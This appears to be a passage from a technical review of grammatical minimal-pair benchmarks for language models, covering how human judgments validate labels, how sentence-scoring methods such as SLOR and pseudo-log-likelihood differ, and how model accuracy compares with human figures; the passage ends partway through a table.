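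Participants saw 528 items, and Popa and colleagues analyzed 508 of them. They excluded 13 for flaws such as a second agreement error, and eight for lacking a consistent answer key (one item had both problems). They did not cite low support among participants as a reason. But they found the flaws after participants had seen the items, so they may have noticed some of them because of the participants' answers.

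Of the 508 items, 488 contrast a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. Participants chose the intended sentence in 24,336 of 25,348 trials (96%), and the majority did so on 487 of the 488 items. The one exception tests object marking and animacy, and the researchers annotated its supposedly worse sentence as degraded, not ungrammatical.

In the other 20 items, both sentences are grammatical but one should sound more natural, for example because it leaves out a subject pronoun that Romanian doesn't need. Speakers agreed just as strongly on these items (97.1%) as on those with an ungrammatical sentence, so high agreement doesn't prove that the rejected sentence is ungrammatical.

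Popa and colleagues also report that two participants chose the same sentence 93.1% of the time. This is lower than 96% because two people who each have a 96% chance of choosing the intended sentence will match in 0.96² + 0.04² = 92.3% of cases.

A few pairs appeared in two experiments with different participants. For ten pairs about clitic doubling (where a sentence expresses an object twice, once as a short pronoun), agreement was 97.2% in one group and 93.0% in the other. For five pairs about nominalization, it was 93.9% and 95.2%. Differences of a few points between benchmarks can therefore come from the choice of participants alone, at least when the sets of pairs are small.

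Two or three annotators checked each of the 6,000 pairs written by Claude. They could answer that the intended sentence was correct, that both were, or that neither was. If they answered that both were correct, they also marked which one they preferred. Popa and colleagues kept only pairs with perfect agreement.

Unanimity is often easy to reach with only two or three annotators. If each annotator has an 80% chance of accepting a pair, two will both accept it 64% of the time and three will all accept it 51% of the time. Even a pair that divides speakers evenly will pass two annotators 25% of the time. The advantage of this check is that annotators could report that both sentences were good or both bad, which a forced choice does not allow.

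The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. Two annotators judging the same pair agreed on whether to accept it 97.4% of the time. At that rate, annotators should have disagreed on at least 80 of the 6,000 pairs, but Popa and colleagues dropped only 58. They may have revised or settled some disputed pairs first.

### Leaving out whole phenomena

For BLiMP-NL, Suijkerbuijk and colleagues published all 84 paradigms but advised users to leave out five of the 22 phenomena when comparing models. Only one of these, parasitic gaps, is excluded because of human judgments, as speakers tend to accept the supposedly ungrammatical version. They exclude two others because a 5-gram model does very well on them, which suggests that these phenomena don't require knowledge of syntax. They exclude the remaining two because almost all models handle them perfectly.

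Removing the five phenomena would cut 11 paradigms and leave 73. Keeping the items in the published dataset lets users reverse the decision. But removing what is easy for models makes the benchmark harder for them and does not show whether its labels are right. A score on the reduced set is suitable for ranking models but is a poor estimate of how much Dutch grammar they have learned, because it omits some of what they have learned best. Suijkerbuijk and colleagues themselves note that a model's failure on an easy phenomenon would still be informative.

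### How many labels lack support

In their reanalysis of BLiMP and QFrBLiMP, Tang and Qu call a label unsupported if at most half of the judges chose the intended sentence.

| | BLiMP | QFrBLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs analyzed | 348 | 1,693 |
| Judges per pair | 19 to 21 | 12 |
| Unsupported labels (support of 50% or less) | 19 (5.5%) | 112 (6.6%) |
| Support below 75% | 50 (14.4%) | 255 (15.1%) |
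| Split-half reliability | 0.537 | 0.454 |

One of BLiMP's 19 unsupported labels is for the pair "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from", on which the judges split evenly. The pair follows the same pattern as the one about talking to Julia, whose paradigm has individual agreement of 75%. A paradigm can still pass the four-of-five rule with one such pair in its sample.

If 19 of 348 labels are unsupported, 94.5% have majority support, which is less than the published 96.4%, a figure that implies 12 unsupported labels. There are two likely reasons for the difference. First, Tang and Qu count ties as unsupported, whereas Warstadt and colleagues may have resolved some ties in favor of the label. Second, the released file has 70 paradigm labels, three more than the number of paradigms in the published benchmark. If the extra labels include the two rejected paradigms, these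 account for at least four of the seven additional unsupported labels.

Split-half reliability measures how stable the support values are. Tang and Qu divided each pair's judges into two random halves, calculated support from each half and correlated the two rankings of the pairs. A correlation of 1 means the halves rank the pairs identically, 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and values around 0.5 are modest. Full panels are more reliable than half panels, so the Spearman-Brown formula is usually used to estimate full-panel reliability, which is roughly 0.70 for BLiMP and 0.62 for QFrBLiMP.

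These values are low partly because most pairs have high support, which leaves little difference between them to measure, so they don't mean that judges answer at random. But they are a reason to be careful about calling a particular label unsupported. A pair that 65% of speakers would support has a 12% chance of getting ten votes or fewer from 20 judges, and a 21% chance of getting six or fewer from 12.

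Tang and Qu also tested this directly by comparing the vote of five randomly chosen judges with the verdict of the rest. When five BLiMP judges failed to support a label, the remaining judges also failed to support it in only 32% of cases. For QFrBLiMP, the figure was 43%.

The true rates of unsupported labels are probably somewhat lower than 5.5% and 6.6%. Many more pairs have true support a little above 50% than a little below it, so chance moves more pairs into the unsupported group than out of it. These chance errors affect the list of bad pairs more than the overall rate, and a builder who deleted all 112 French pairs on that list would very likely delete some good ones.

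### What strict filtering removes

Tang and Qu stress that a pair can be valid even if judges do not support its label. Judges may disagree because of dialect differences, a small difference in acceptability, or the way the task works. Stricter thresholds remove more of these valid pairs along with the faulty ones. Requiring at least 75% support would remove about one pair in seven from each of the two benchmarks, and the majority agrees with the label on more than half of those pairs.

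The losses would not be spread evenly over the grammar. In QFrBLiMP, judges agreed with their own majority least often on these phenomena:

| Phenomenon | Agreement with the majority | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Orphan prepositions | 69.84% | 63 |
| Parasitic dependencies with *dont* ("of which") | 72.78% | 60 |
| Subject islands | 75.28% | 60 |
| Noun-phrase islands | 75.56% | 60 |
| Word meaning | 78.69% | 113 |

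A rule that kept only phenomena above 80% would remove all five, or 356 of 1,761 pairs. Four of the five phenomena concern syntax that linguists write articles about. The remaining pairs would include nearly everything on negation, agreement and the spelling of verb endings, so the benchmark would have cleaner labels but test less of the syntax that is hard to learn.

Dialect is a problem for both lenient and strict rules. Warstadt and colleagues warn that some BLiMP contrasts exist in mainstream American and British English but not in many other dialects. For example, some speakers accept "Suzy don't lie", which would count as unacceptable in BLiMP. Suppose 30% of the judges speak a dialect that allows both "don't" and "doesn't" here, and choose between them at random. Support for "doesn't" is then about 85%. The pair would pass a majority rule, and a model that has learned the other dialect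 may be marked wrong on it. A 90% rule would remove the pair, although 70% of the judges firmly prefer "doesn't". Knowing which judges speak which dialect would help more than changing the threshold, because a benchmark builder could then check whether speakers of the intended variety agree.

When acceptability is a matter of degree, a strict filter keeps pairs with large or very consistent differences and removes many with smaller, less consistent ones. It would probably remove the nine Dutch paradigms with low rater reliability, even though the ratings suggest that people differed on them only in degree. A benchmark without such cases cannot be used to test whether a model is also less certain where speakers are less certain.

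Removing judges raises agreement just as removing pairs does. Popa and colleagues kept all participants, but report that excluding the six sessions with accuracy below 80% would have raised the human result from 96% to 96.7%. Suijkerbuijk and colleagues also kept everyone, but marked the participants whose ratings did not differ significantly between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. These participants may have been careless or may have a different grammar, and their agreement with the labels does not show which. Attention checks that are independent of the labels, like those in the BLiMP study, avoid using the labels to select the judges who validate them.

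A builder can also keep disputed pairs and publish every judgment, so that users can set their own threshold and see how much their results depend on it. Tang and Qu found only three public minimal-pair datasets that do this: BLiMP, QFrBLiMP and BLiMP-NL.

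## How a model's preference is scored

The basic rule compares the total log-probabilities of the two sentences. Researchers also divide these totals by sentence length, correct for word frequency, score only the critical region, or ask the model which sentence is better. These methods can give opposite results for the same pair.

### Totals, averages and SLOR

For a sentence s with N tokens and B bytes (a byte is a unit of computer storage), the main whole-sentence scores are:

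| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Total | log P(s) |
| Per token | log P(s) / N |
| Per byte | log P(s) / B |
| SLOR | [log P(s) − log U(s)] / N |

U(s) is the unigram probability, the product of the tokens' relative frequencies. SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, therefore measures how much more predictable the tokens are in this sentence than from their frequencies alone. Under each formula, the model gets the pair right if the acceptable sentence has the higher score.

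Dividing a sentence's total log-probability by its number of tokens counteracts the penalty on longer sentences, but the token count depends on how each model splits words. The number of bytes is the same for every model, though it depends on the script. In UTF-8, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte and a Cyrillic letter takes two.

In this invented example, the scores disagree:

| | Acceptable sentence | Unacceptable sentence | Higher score |
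|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 6 | 5 | |
| Unigram log-probability | −48 | −38 | |
| Total log-probability | −30 | −28 | Unacceptable |
| Per token | −5.0 | −5.6 | Acceptable |
| SLOR | 3.0 | 2.0 | Acceptable |

Suppose the sentences differ only by one extra token in the acceptable one, and the other five tokens have the same log-probabilities in both. The extra token has a log-probability of −2, so the acceptable sentence has the lower total. Its per-token average is higher, though, because the other tokens average −5.6. Its SLOR is also higher, because the extra token is rare in general, with a unigram log-probability of −10, but fairly predictable in this sentence. The per-byte comparison depends on the sentences' lengths in bytes. If the acceptable sentence has 29 bytes and the other has 28, their scores are −1.03 and −1.00, so the unacceptable sentence scores higher, as it does on the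 total.

If the longer sentence were the unacceptable one, the same numbers would make the total right and the per-token score and SLOR wrong, so the example doesn't show that totals are worse.

The total, the per-token score and SLOR always rank the two sentences the same way when both contain the same tokens in a different order, as in the Dutch pair with *heeft Roos* and *Roos heeft*. The choice of score matters most when the sentences differ in length or word frequency.

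A Ukrainian benchmark shows how large the effect of dividing by length can be. Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, tested 19 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 1,444 pairs. In each pair, one sentence follows the written standard and the other breaks it. These are the average accuracies:

| Phenomenon | Pairs | Total | Per token |
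|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 300 | 95.1% | 88.6% |
| Adjective agreement | 300 | 86.9% | 82.2% |
| Numerals with nouns | 300 | 84.5% | 83.9% |
| Expressions copied from Russian | 184 | 77.3% | 64.9% |
| Verb government | 60 | 76.8% | 66.4% |
| Vocative | 300 | 15.3% | 32.3% |

Dividing a sentence's score by its length lowers accuracy on five of the six phenomena and doubles it on the vocative, the form of a name used to address someone. "Oleh, come in" should be *Olezhe, zaidy*, but most models give a higher probability to *Oleh, zaidy*. The vocative is on average 0.46 tokens longer, which lowers its total score.

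Dividing a sentence's score by its number of tokens raises accuracy on the vocative from 56% to 95% for Lapa 12B, a model with additional training on Ukrainian. The multilingual models reach only 22.7% even with this division, so Babarytskyi and colleagues conclude that length does not explain why these models fail. That seems right, but Lapa's 95% may be too high, because dividing by length favors the longer form, which tends to be the correct one in these pairs.

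### How strong the corrections should be

SLOR applies the same correction to every model. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, tested whether this is justified. They added two adjustable numbers to the formula and called the result MORCELA:

MORCELA = [log P(s) − β × log U(s) + γ] / N

β sets the strength of the frequency correction. A positive γ raises the scores of short sentences more than those of long ones, which undoes part of the division by length. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the formula is SLOR.

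MORCELA's β and γ were fitted separately for each of 16 English models, using 7-point ratings of 1,450 sentences from the experiments by Sprouse and colleagues. On sentences left out of the fit, MORCELA scores correlated better with human ratings than SLOR scores did for every model. The largest gain in correlation was 0.17, for two of the bigger models. Ratings from two random halves of the human raters correlated at 0.86, which is a rough ceiling for the models' correlations.

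The fitted values show that SLOR corrects too much for both length and frequency. All the models needed a substantial frequency correction, but larger models needed a weaker one. Tjuatja and colleagues attribute this to larger models' better use of context. For example, the name of a chemical compound is rare overall but not in a chemistry article, so a model that predicts it well there needs less correction for its rarity. But most of the improvement came with γ, and adjusting β alone brought little or nothing.

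With β = 0.75 and γ = 10, roughly in the range of the fitted values, the acceptable sentence in the invented example scores 2.67 and the unacceptable one scores 2.10. The acceptable sentence still scores higher, but by 0.57 instead of 1.0.

These results concern ratings of single sentences that vary in length and vocabulary. Minimal pairs already control for much of this variation, so the gain in accuracy on pairs could be much smaller. Fitting β and γ also requires human ratings, which most benchmarks lack. Without them, researchers can still report both the total and SLOR and check whether their conclusions depend on which score they use.

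SLOR requires token frequencies from the model's training text, which is often secret. For one family of models, Tjuatja and colleagues estimated these frequencies from 100,000 texts generated by the largest model they tested in that family.

Tjuatja and colleagues left the first token out of the scores for models trained without a start-of-text marker, including the Pythia family. For BLiMP pairs that differ in their first word, such as "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain", these models' scores therefore reflect only how the first word affects the words that follow.

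### Scoring only the critical word

Prefix methods compare probabilities at a single point in the sentence. The one-prefix method compares two words after the same beginning, or prefix, and the two-prefix method compares the same word after two different prefixes:

| Method | The model is right if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-prefix | log P(good word \| prefix) > log P(bad word \| prefix) | "The cat **eats**" against "The cat **eat**" |
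| Two-prefix | log P(word \| good prefix) > log P(word \| bad prefix) | "The cat **eats**" against "The cats **eats**" |

Both methods ignore everything after the critical word. Warstadt and colleagues explain why this can matter using "The cats are numerous" and "The cats is numerous". Suppose a model gives "is" a log-probability of −2.5 after "The cats" and gives "are" −3.0. If "numerous" then gets −7 after "are" and −10 after "is", the last two words total −10 in the grammatical sentence and −12.5 in the ungrammatical one. Judged on the full sentences, the model gets the pair right because "are numerous" is a common phrase, even though it preferred the wrong verb.

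Warstadt and colleagues compared the methods on the parts of BLiMP that allow the comparison. The results were similar when averaged over many paradigms but differed for some phenomena. Transformer-XL, a neural model trained on Wikipedia, did much worse on both kinds of agreement and on binding (the rules on what a reflexive can refer to) when scored on whole sentences. Its predictions for the irrelevant last words often reversed a correct preference at the critical word. GPT-2, by contrast, did better on binding when scored on whole sentences.

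BLiMP kept the whole-sentence method because many of its paradigms fit neither prefix method. Prefix methods work only if the critical word, and nothing before it, settles which sentence is acceptable. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), the multilingual agreement benchmark, also scores whole sentences, partly because the verb can come before or after its subject. If the verb comes first, the prefix doesn't show whether it should be singular or plural.

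*MultiBLiMP 1.0* also reports a model's certainty, the difference between the two log-probabilities. A large difference does not always mean that the model is right. Of the four models that Warstadt and colleagues tested, only GPT-2 showed a fairly steady rise in accuracy as the difference grew.

### Masked models

BERT and similar models do not read from left to right. They learn to fill in a hidden, or masked, token using the words on both sides, so they don't directly provide a sentence log-probability. The usual substitute, introduced by Salazar and colleagues in 2020, is the pseudo-log-likelihood. It hides each token in turn and adds up the results:

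PLL(s) = Σ log P(token i | all the other tokens in s)

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study of how BERT learns syntax, counts a BLiMP pair as correct if the model gives the acceptable sentence a higher pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL) than the unacceptable one.

The pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL) adds up the log probability of each token given all the other tokens in the sentence, so it is not the log probability of the sentence itself. One error can therefore lower the score twice. In "The cats annoys Tim", the agreement error makes "annoys" unlikely given "cats" and "cats" unlikely given "annoys".

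Scoring each token with all the others visible also inflates the scores of words that consist of several tokens. Suppose that a model splits "glaciers" into "glac" and "iers". With "iers" visible, "glac" is almost certain and might get −0.2, and with "glac" visible, "iers" might get −0.1. The word's total of −0.3 makes it look highly predictable, even if nothing else in the sentence suggests glaciers. In 2023, Kauf and Ivanova proposed also hiding the later tokens of the same word when scoring a token. "Glac" might then get −9.0, which would bring the word's total to −9.1. Suijkerbuijk and colleagues used this version for the Dutch masked models, partly because it agrees better with the scores of left-to-right models.

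### Four methods on the same Dutch pairs

Suijkerbuijk and colleagues also compared scoring methods for left-to-right models. These are the accuracies of the four models at the top of their rankings by probability:

| Model | Default score | SLOR | Critical region | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large (Dutch) | 92% | 91% | 92% | not tested |
| GEITje 7B | 91% | 86% | 91% | not tested |
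| GEITje 7B chat | 90% | 87% | 91% | 68% |
| GEITje ultra DPO | 91% | 87% | 91% | 53% or 58% |

GPT-2 large comes first under all three probability scores, although the GEITje models have about nine times as many parameters. Its lead over them is one or two points by default and four or five with SLOR. Suijkerbuijk and colleagues suggest that word frequency had helped the models choose the grammatical sentences, and they recommend SLOR for comparing models. However, the results of Tjuatja and colleagues suggest that SLOR may correct too much, and more so for larger models, in which case part of GEITje's drop could come from the correction itself.

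Scoring the critical region changes overall accuracy only slightly, but it raises scores considerably for agreement between reflexives and their subjects. Prompting gives far lower accuracy. (For GEITje ultra DPO, the paper's ranking lists 58% and its detailed results 53%.)

Papers often don't make clear which formula produced their scores. Suijkerbuijk and colleagues describe their default as a comparison of sentence probabilities but label it "perplexity", which normally means a per-token measure. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which presents the HELM test suite, includes BLiMP and credits a model for giving the acceptable sequence the "higher probability". That could mean either a total or a per-token average, whereas BLiMP uses totals. The two formulas give the same result when both sentences have the same number of tokens, but BLiMP matches sentences by vocabulary entries,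 so their token counts can differ. Anyone who compares HELM's scores with those in the BLiMP paper should therefore check the code first.

### Asking the model directly

Researchers can prompt a model to say which of two sentences is better. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, warned that this tests both whether the model has the relevant grammatical knowledge and whether it can report that knowledge when asked.

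One study tested six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families on 390 BLiMP pairs and 345 pairs from SyntaxGym, another English test suite. For each pair, it compared the probabilities of the two sentences directly and also asked the models two kinds of question, each worded three ways. The first kind asked whether a single sentence was good English. The second showed both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and the study compared the probabilities of the two numbers as answers, averaged over both orders.

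Comparing the sentences' probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. Prompts worked better when they showed both sentences instead of one, at least for models that scored above chance. Hu and Levy also ran word-prediction tasks and found that the further a prompt's task was from predicting the next word, the less closely the answers matched the direct measurements. They conclude that a poor result from prompting does not prove that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge being tested.

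Prompting can underestimate a model. In the Dutch results, GEITje 7B chat chose the right sentence in 90% of pairs by probability but in 68% when asked. When Suijkerbuijk and colleagues asked for ratings from 1 to 7, the models mostly gave both sentences of a pair the same score. In White and Arase's English study, however, the large Qwen model did better with yes-or-no questions than with sentence probabilities.

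### When the order decides the answer

Babarytskyi and colleagues also asked their 19 models which of two sentences, labelled A and B, followed standard Ukrainian. They presented every pair in both orders and measured order consistency, the share of pairs on which a model chose the same sentence both times. A model that picks letters at random would score about 50%, and one that always answers "A" would score 0%. Ten of the 19 models scored below 5%.

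| Model | Total log-probability | Prompting | Order consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MamayLM 4B, instruction-tuned | 86.8% | 86.7% | 76% |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 76.6% | 73.1% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 73.6% | 73.8% | 63% |
| Lapa 12B, instruction-tuned | 88.6% | 98.6% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 80.1% | 84.6% | 19% |
| Lapa 12B, base | 88.9% | 75.8% | 0% |

Instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests) mattered more than model size. No base model exceeded 20% consistency. Among the four models above 60%, only Gemma 3 4B showed a statistically significant difference between probability and prompting.

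Babarytskyi and colleagues argue that the prompted accuracy of inconsistent models reflects their preference for a letter, not grammar. Their own scoring method makes this doubtful. For each order, they calculated a margin:

margin = log P(letter of the correct sentence) − log P(letter of the other sentence)

A pair counts as correct if the average of its two margins is positive. Suppose a model prefers the letter "A" by 3 and the correct sentence by 1. The margin is 1 + 3 = 4 when the correct sentence is A and 1 − 3 = −2 when it is B. The model answers "A" both times, so it is inconsistent, but the average margin is 1 because the letter preference cancels out. A constant preference for a letter therefore cannot explain Gemma 3 12B's score of 84.6% or the Lapa base model's 75.8%. Low consistency does show that these models' letter answers would be nearly useless without the probabilities.

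The instruction-tuned Lapa model scored ten points higher when prompted than when judged by sentence probability. Its prompted accuracy of 98.6% means about 20 errors in 1,444 pairs, so it must have got at least 280 of the 300 vocative pairs (93%) right. By total log-probability, it got only 58% of them right. A likely reason is that the prompt is about the standard, while sentence probability reflects how people write, and many people write *Oleh* where the standard requires *Olezhe*. For a benchmark of written norms, prompting may therefore measure knowledge that sentence probabilities miss.

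### Changing the wording of the prompt

Liu and Reiter (2026), in *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm*, tested larger models on 1,184 pairs from Sprouse and colleagues' material. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose the more acceptable sentence in each pair, and repeated each question 50 times. In one prompt, they told the model to act as a linguist and gave it long instructions. In a second, shorter prompt, they told the model it was a participant in an experiment. In a third, they split the short version between two kinds of message.

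People chose the intended sentence about 93% of the time, and most of the models chose it more often. The wording made little difference. Liu and Reiter measured how far each model's distribution of accuracies across phenomena was from the human one, where 0 means identical. The distance ranged from 0.015 to 0.020 for Llama and from 0.042 to 0.052 for Claude, whose accuracy was often close to 100%. The distance doesn't depend on which phenomena are hard, so a model could match the human distribution while failing on different phenomena. People had the most trouble with ellipsis, and the models had the most trouble with binding.

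All three prompts ask for the same answer, "sentence 1" or "sentence 2", so they test only a narrow range of wordings. Liu and Reiter do not report switching the order of the sentences, and their sample prompts put the acceptable one first. If the acceptable sentence always came first, a bias toward answering "sentence 1" would raise accuracy, and repeating the question 50 times would not reveal the bias.

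### Models that do not reveal their probabilities

Many commercial models return only text, without token probabilities. OpenAI removed access to the probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. Researchers cannot estimate these probabilities by sampling text from a model, because even an ordinary sentence is far too improbable to turn up.

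The remaining method is to prompt the model to choose between the two sentences, showing each pair in both orders. A strict rule counts a pair as correct only if the model chooses the intended sentence both times. Under this rule, a model that always chooses the first sentence gets 0%, and one that guesses gets 25%. Both would get 50% if each answer counted separately, so the strict rule makes it easier to tell a position bias from guessing. Reporting how often the model chooses the same sentence in both orders also shows how many of its answers depend on position.

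Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how strongly it prefers an answer. With 50 repetitions, the standard error of the estimated share of responses giving that answer is at most about seven percentage points. The temperature setting, which controls how random the output is, should be 1. At 0.5, the value that Liu and Reiter used, odds of 2 to 1 between two one-token answers become 4 to 1, which overstates the model's preference. Even at 1, this method estimates the probability of an answer to a question, not the probability of a sentence.

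Some interfaces return the probabilities of the answer tokens. Researchers can then average the margins over both orders, which cancels a constant preference for one position. They can also try the same prompt on an open model and compare that model's answers with its sentence probabilities. Close agreement would make the prompt more credible but would not guarantee that a closed model responds to it the same way.

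## What a comparison of human and model accuracy shows

When Warstadt and colleagues published BLiMP in 2020, no model they tested matched people on the benchmark as a whole. GPT-2, the best of the four, chose the intended sentence in 81.5% of pairs, while individual human judgments matched the label 88.6% of the time. The gap varied widely between phenomena (all figures are percentages):

| | 5-gram | LSTM | GPT-2 | People | GPT-2 minus people |
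|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 61.2 | 69.8 | 81.5 | 88.6 | −7.1 |
| Anaphor agreement | 47.9 | 91.7 | 99.6 | 97.5 | +2.1 |
| Ellipsis | 36.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 85.0 | +1.6 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 60.3 | 80.1 | 89.0 | 90.9 | −1.9 |
| Negative polarity items | 45.5 | 51.7 | 78.9 | 88.1 | −9.2 |
| Argument structure | 71.9 | 73.2 | 78.3 | 90.0 | −11.7 |
| Islands | 57.2 | 46.6 | 70.6 | 84.9 | −14.3 |
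| Quantifiers | 53.5 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 | −15.3 |

GPT-2 was slightly more accurate than individual people on a few phenomena. It scored lowest on islands, although it trailed people by one point more on quantifiers, such as "fewer than six", than on islands. Its average on subject-verb agreement was near human, but its accuracy fell by 22 points when a noun of the opposite number came between subject and verb, as in "The sisters of Cheryl bake".

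### The projection of 10^20 tokens

To see how much more text would help, Warstadt and colleagues retrained the LSTM and Transformer-XL on samples of Wikipedia, the largest 512 times the size of the smallest. They fitted a line to accuracy against the logarithm of sample size. Each doubling of the text raised the LSTM's accuracy by 6.2 points on anaphor agreement, but only 0.8 on negative polarity items and 0.4 on islands. They estimated that at these rates the two models would need well over 10^20 tokens to reach human performance on these hardest phenomena.

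A simple calculation reproduces the size of that number. The LSTM was trained on 83 million tokens and scored 36.4 points below humans on negative polarity items. If it gained 0.78 points with each doubling of the training data, it would need about 47 doublings, or roughly 10^22 tokens, to match them. For islands, the same calculation gives about 10^40 tokens.

The projection assumed that the line would stay straight. Warstadt and colleagues suspected that the curve is S-shaped and only looks straight over the range they tested, and their GPT-2 results didn't fit the line. By their estimate, GPT-2's training text had about 8 billion tokens, between six and seven doublings more than the LSTM's. At the LSTM's rates of improvement, a model trained on that much text would score 49% on islands and 57% on negative polarity items, but GPT-2 scored 70.6% and 78.9%. Its larger number of parameters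 probably wasn't the reason, since four versions of GPT-2 had nearly the same overall accuracy even though the largest was 13 times the size of the smallest.

### English scores since 2020

Larger models have improved on GPT-2's score, but mostly when researchers ask them about the sentences. Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, tested six models on all of BLiMP with nine scoring methods. Three of the methods are shown here for four of the models:

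| Model | Total log-probability | Total within a template | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 79.6% | 84.4% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3-70B, instruction-tuned | 77.1% | 83.5% | 88.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 82.5% | 84.0% | 84.1% |
| Qwen2-57B | 80.4% | 83.9% | 89.0% |

The template puts "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" before each sentence, and the model's score is the log-probability of the whole text. The last method, which White and Arase also used, is a yes/no question about single sentences. Combining these two methods gave the best result, 90.2%, with Qwen2.

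The models that Ide and colleagues tested are no more accurate than GPT-2 when scored by total log-probability, the method that Warstadt and colleagues used. Yet one of them, Llama-3-70B, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 2,000 times as many as GPT-2. Ide and colleagues ran compressed versions of the models, which may have reduced their accuracy somewhat, but Hu, Wilcox and colleagues also got about 80% from both Llama-3-70B and a small GPT-2 on several English benchmarks combined.

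*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, reports the median accuracy of many models on each BLiMP phenomenon. The median is above 85% for every kind of agreement, but below 75% for islands, negative polarity items, binding, argument structure and quantifiers. Models that do well on one phenomenon tend to do well on the others. The review includes models of very different sizes, so its medians describe a typical model rather than the best ones.

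Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Explain-then-Process*, came closer to that limit by asking commercial models which of two sentences was more acceptable. OpenAI's GPT-4o got nearly everything right on many paradigms, so they kept only those on which it scored 90% or less and used 50 pairs from each. They had a model write a short explanation of the relevant rule for beginners, then gave it to the model being tested with each pair. When GPT-4o also reasoned step by step, it averaged 95.2% on these hard paradigms, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 92.7%.

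For negative polarity items, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.3% to 98.7%. Accuracy on islands improved less. With an explanation but no step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o scored 79.1% or 81.6%, depending on which model had written the explanation, and 71.6% when the explanation was of an irrelevant rule. The explanations also gave the tested model some help that people did not have, because the model that wrote them had been given labelled pairs from the same paradigm.

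These figures cover only the hard paradigms, so setting them directly against BLiMP's human scores would understate the model. BLiMP has eight island paradigms, and Scheinberg and colleagues kept at most five from any phenomenon. If GPT-4o scored at least 90% on the other three, its accuracy on all eight would be at least

(5 × 81.6 + 3 × 90) / 8 = 84.8%

which is practically equal to the 84.9% for individual people. On negative polarity items, GPT-4o's 98.7% is above 90%, so its accuracy on all seven paradigms would be lowest if only one of them was among the hard ones. Even then it would be at least 91%, compared with 88.1% for people.

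The projection therefore now looks too pessimistic. OpenAI has not said how much text GPT-4o was trained on, but 10^20 tokens would be almost seven million times Llama-3's 15 trillion. The pessimism was more justified for plain sentence probabilities, whose accuracy has improved little overall with much more training text. All these results come from models released by 2024, and newer ones probably do better. In Liu and Reiter's forced-choice test on sentences from the linguistics literature, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy was often close to 100%.

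A high BLiMP score on negative polarity items also covers less than the category's name suggests. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for such items, points out that all seven of BLiMP's paradigms for them test the word "ever". The score therefore doesn't measure how well a model handles "any" or "yet".

### Which human figure to use

Individual crowd workers agreed with the label 88.6% of the time, while the majority vote agreed with it on 96.4% of pairs. Ide and colleagues mistakenly describe 88.6% as the majority vote of 20 workers and report that their best result is 1.6 points higher. That result is 6.2 points below the actual majority vote, so whether the model scores above or below humans depends on which figure is used.

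Individual accuracy is lower partly because people make careless mistakes. A judge who knows every contrast in the benchmark but answers at random one time in ten will get half of those random answers wrong and score 95%. A model with fixed sentence probabilities makes no random errors of this kind.

The other reason is real disagreement among speakers. If 70% of speakers prefer the intended sentence of a pair, individual accuracy on that pair is 70%, even if every judge answers carefully. A model that always matched the majority would get the pair right. On the BLiMP pairs that people judged, such a model would score 96.4%, which is 7.8 points above individual accuracy, with no information about English beyond what speakers as a group have.

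A model that beats the individual figure matches the labels more often than a typical judge does. To beat the majority figure on the same pairs, a model must choose the intended sentence in at least one pair where most judges did not. BLiMP's sample contains 12 such pairs out of 335. Choosing the intended sentence in these pairs may reflect knowledge of a rule that many speakers fail to apply, but it may also mean that the model has learned the benchmark's errors or the conventions of linguists.

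Scheinberg and colleagues describe a model error that looks rather human. Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes" to "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes". BLiMP labels the second sentence acceptable, because "ever" has to be in the part of the sentence that "only" applies to. The model's paraphrases of the two sentences lost this difference, and it rated both grammatical. But people matched the label on only 72% of judgments in that paradigm. A model that scored 100% there would follow the rule as linguists state it, but would respond quite differently from the people who judged the pairs.

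The human figures also come from only 335 pairs, while the models' scores cover all 67,000. If support varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average over 335 pairs has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, as large as the lead that Ide and colleagues report. Scoring the models on the same 335 pairs would remove this source of error. The majority figure is the better reference for whether a model distinguishes sentences as speakers generally do, and the individual figure is better for whether it makes as many errors as one person would.

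### Accuracy against the label and likeness to people

Suijkerbuijk and colleagues distinguish between two standards. A model can be "superhuman" if the right answers are the labels of linguistic theory, but not if they are people's ratings, which a model can only match or miss. The two standards give different results for parasitic gaps in Dutch, where the models' accuracy was far lower than on any other phenomenon. This counts as failure when judged against theory. But Dutch speakers also rated the two versions of these sentences almost equally, so a model that clearly preferred the intended version would be less like them.

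Two models can also have the same accuracy as people without being equally similar to them. In this invented benchmark of 100 pairs, people choose the intended sentence 95% of the time on 80 clear pairs and 60% of the time on 20 disputed ones:

| | Correct on 80 clear pairs | Correct on 20 disputed pairs | Accuracy | Agreement with a random person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 76 | 12 | 88% | 83% |
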